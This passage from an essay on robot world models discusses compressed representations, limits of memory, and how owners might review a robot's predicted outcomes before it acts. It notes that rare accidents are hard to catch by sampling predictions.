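One way to compress an agent's history is to keep only what the task needs. Zhu calls a compressed representation control sufficient if an agent using it can earn as much of the task's reward as an agent with the full history. If the reward ignores a vase, and the vase doesn't get in the agent's way, a representation that leaves out the vase can be control sufficient. If an engineer later adds a penalty for breaking the vase, a model built on that representation can't predict when the penalty applies.

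Training the model to reproduce whole images keeps more of the scene. However, Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which introduces a Dreamer variant that does not reconstruct images, warns that reconstruction can draw an agent's attention to visually rich details that are irrelevant to its task. For example, an agent whose task involves a plain white vase may attend to patterned wallpaper instead, because the wallpaper has far more detail.

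Memory is another limit. Dreamer 4 can use the last 9.6 seconds of play, about six times as much as earlier Minecraft models could. A robot with the same memory would have no record that the chopping board held raw chicken an hour ago.

### Showing people the prediction first

If a robot can predict the result of its plan, it could show the owner that result before acting. If the owner saw a clear counter with a broken vase below it, they would say no. This would reveal requirements that nobody had thought to write down. It might also suit an owner who is about to go out, since looking at a few pictures of finished kitchens takes less than a minute.

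Some of the necessary technology exists. Lin and colleagues turned Dynalang's predicted sequences back into images, so people could see that the model had taken a hint into account. After the model received text saying that the papers and the bottle were in the living room, one predicted sequence showed the papers on the table and another showed the bottle there. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several world models with a mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero's movements closely match the videos it predicts.

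These results show that people can inspect some predictions and that the predictions can be fairly accurate. None of the three studies tested whether people notice what is wrong with a predicted outcome, or whether their corrections improve the agent's behaviour.

The system also has to produce pictures that an owner can look at. V-JEPA 2 plans with internal codes, which an owner couldn't view without a decoder. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a system that learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it acts, and performs about as well as systems that keep it. Makers who want fast robots will be tempted to do the same. DreamZero does predict as it acts, but it updates its movements about seven times a second, so an owner could approve only an occasional summary.

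Rare accidents are the hardest to catch by watching predicted outcomes. If a plan has a 10% chance of breaking the vase and the owner watches five predicted versions of it, the chance that at least one shows the vase breaking is 41%, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. If the chance of breakage is 1 in 1,000, the owner would have to watch about 3,000 versions to be 95% sure of seeing it. A computer could count the breakages instead, but only if someone had told it to look for broken vases.
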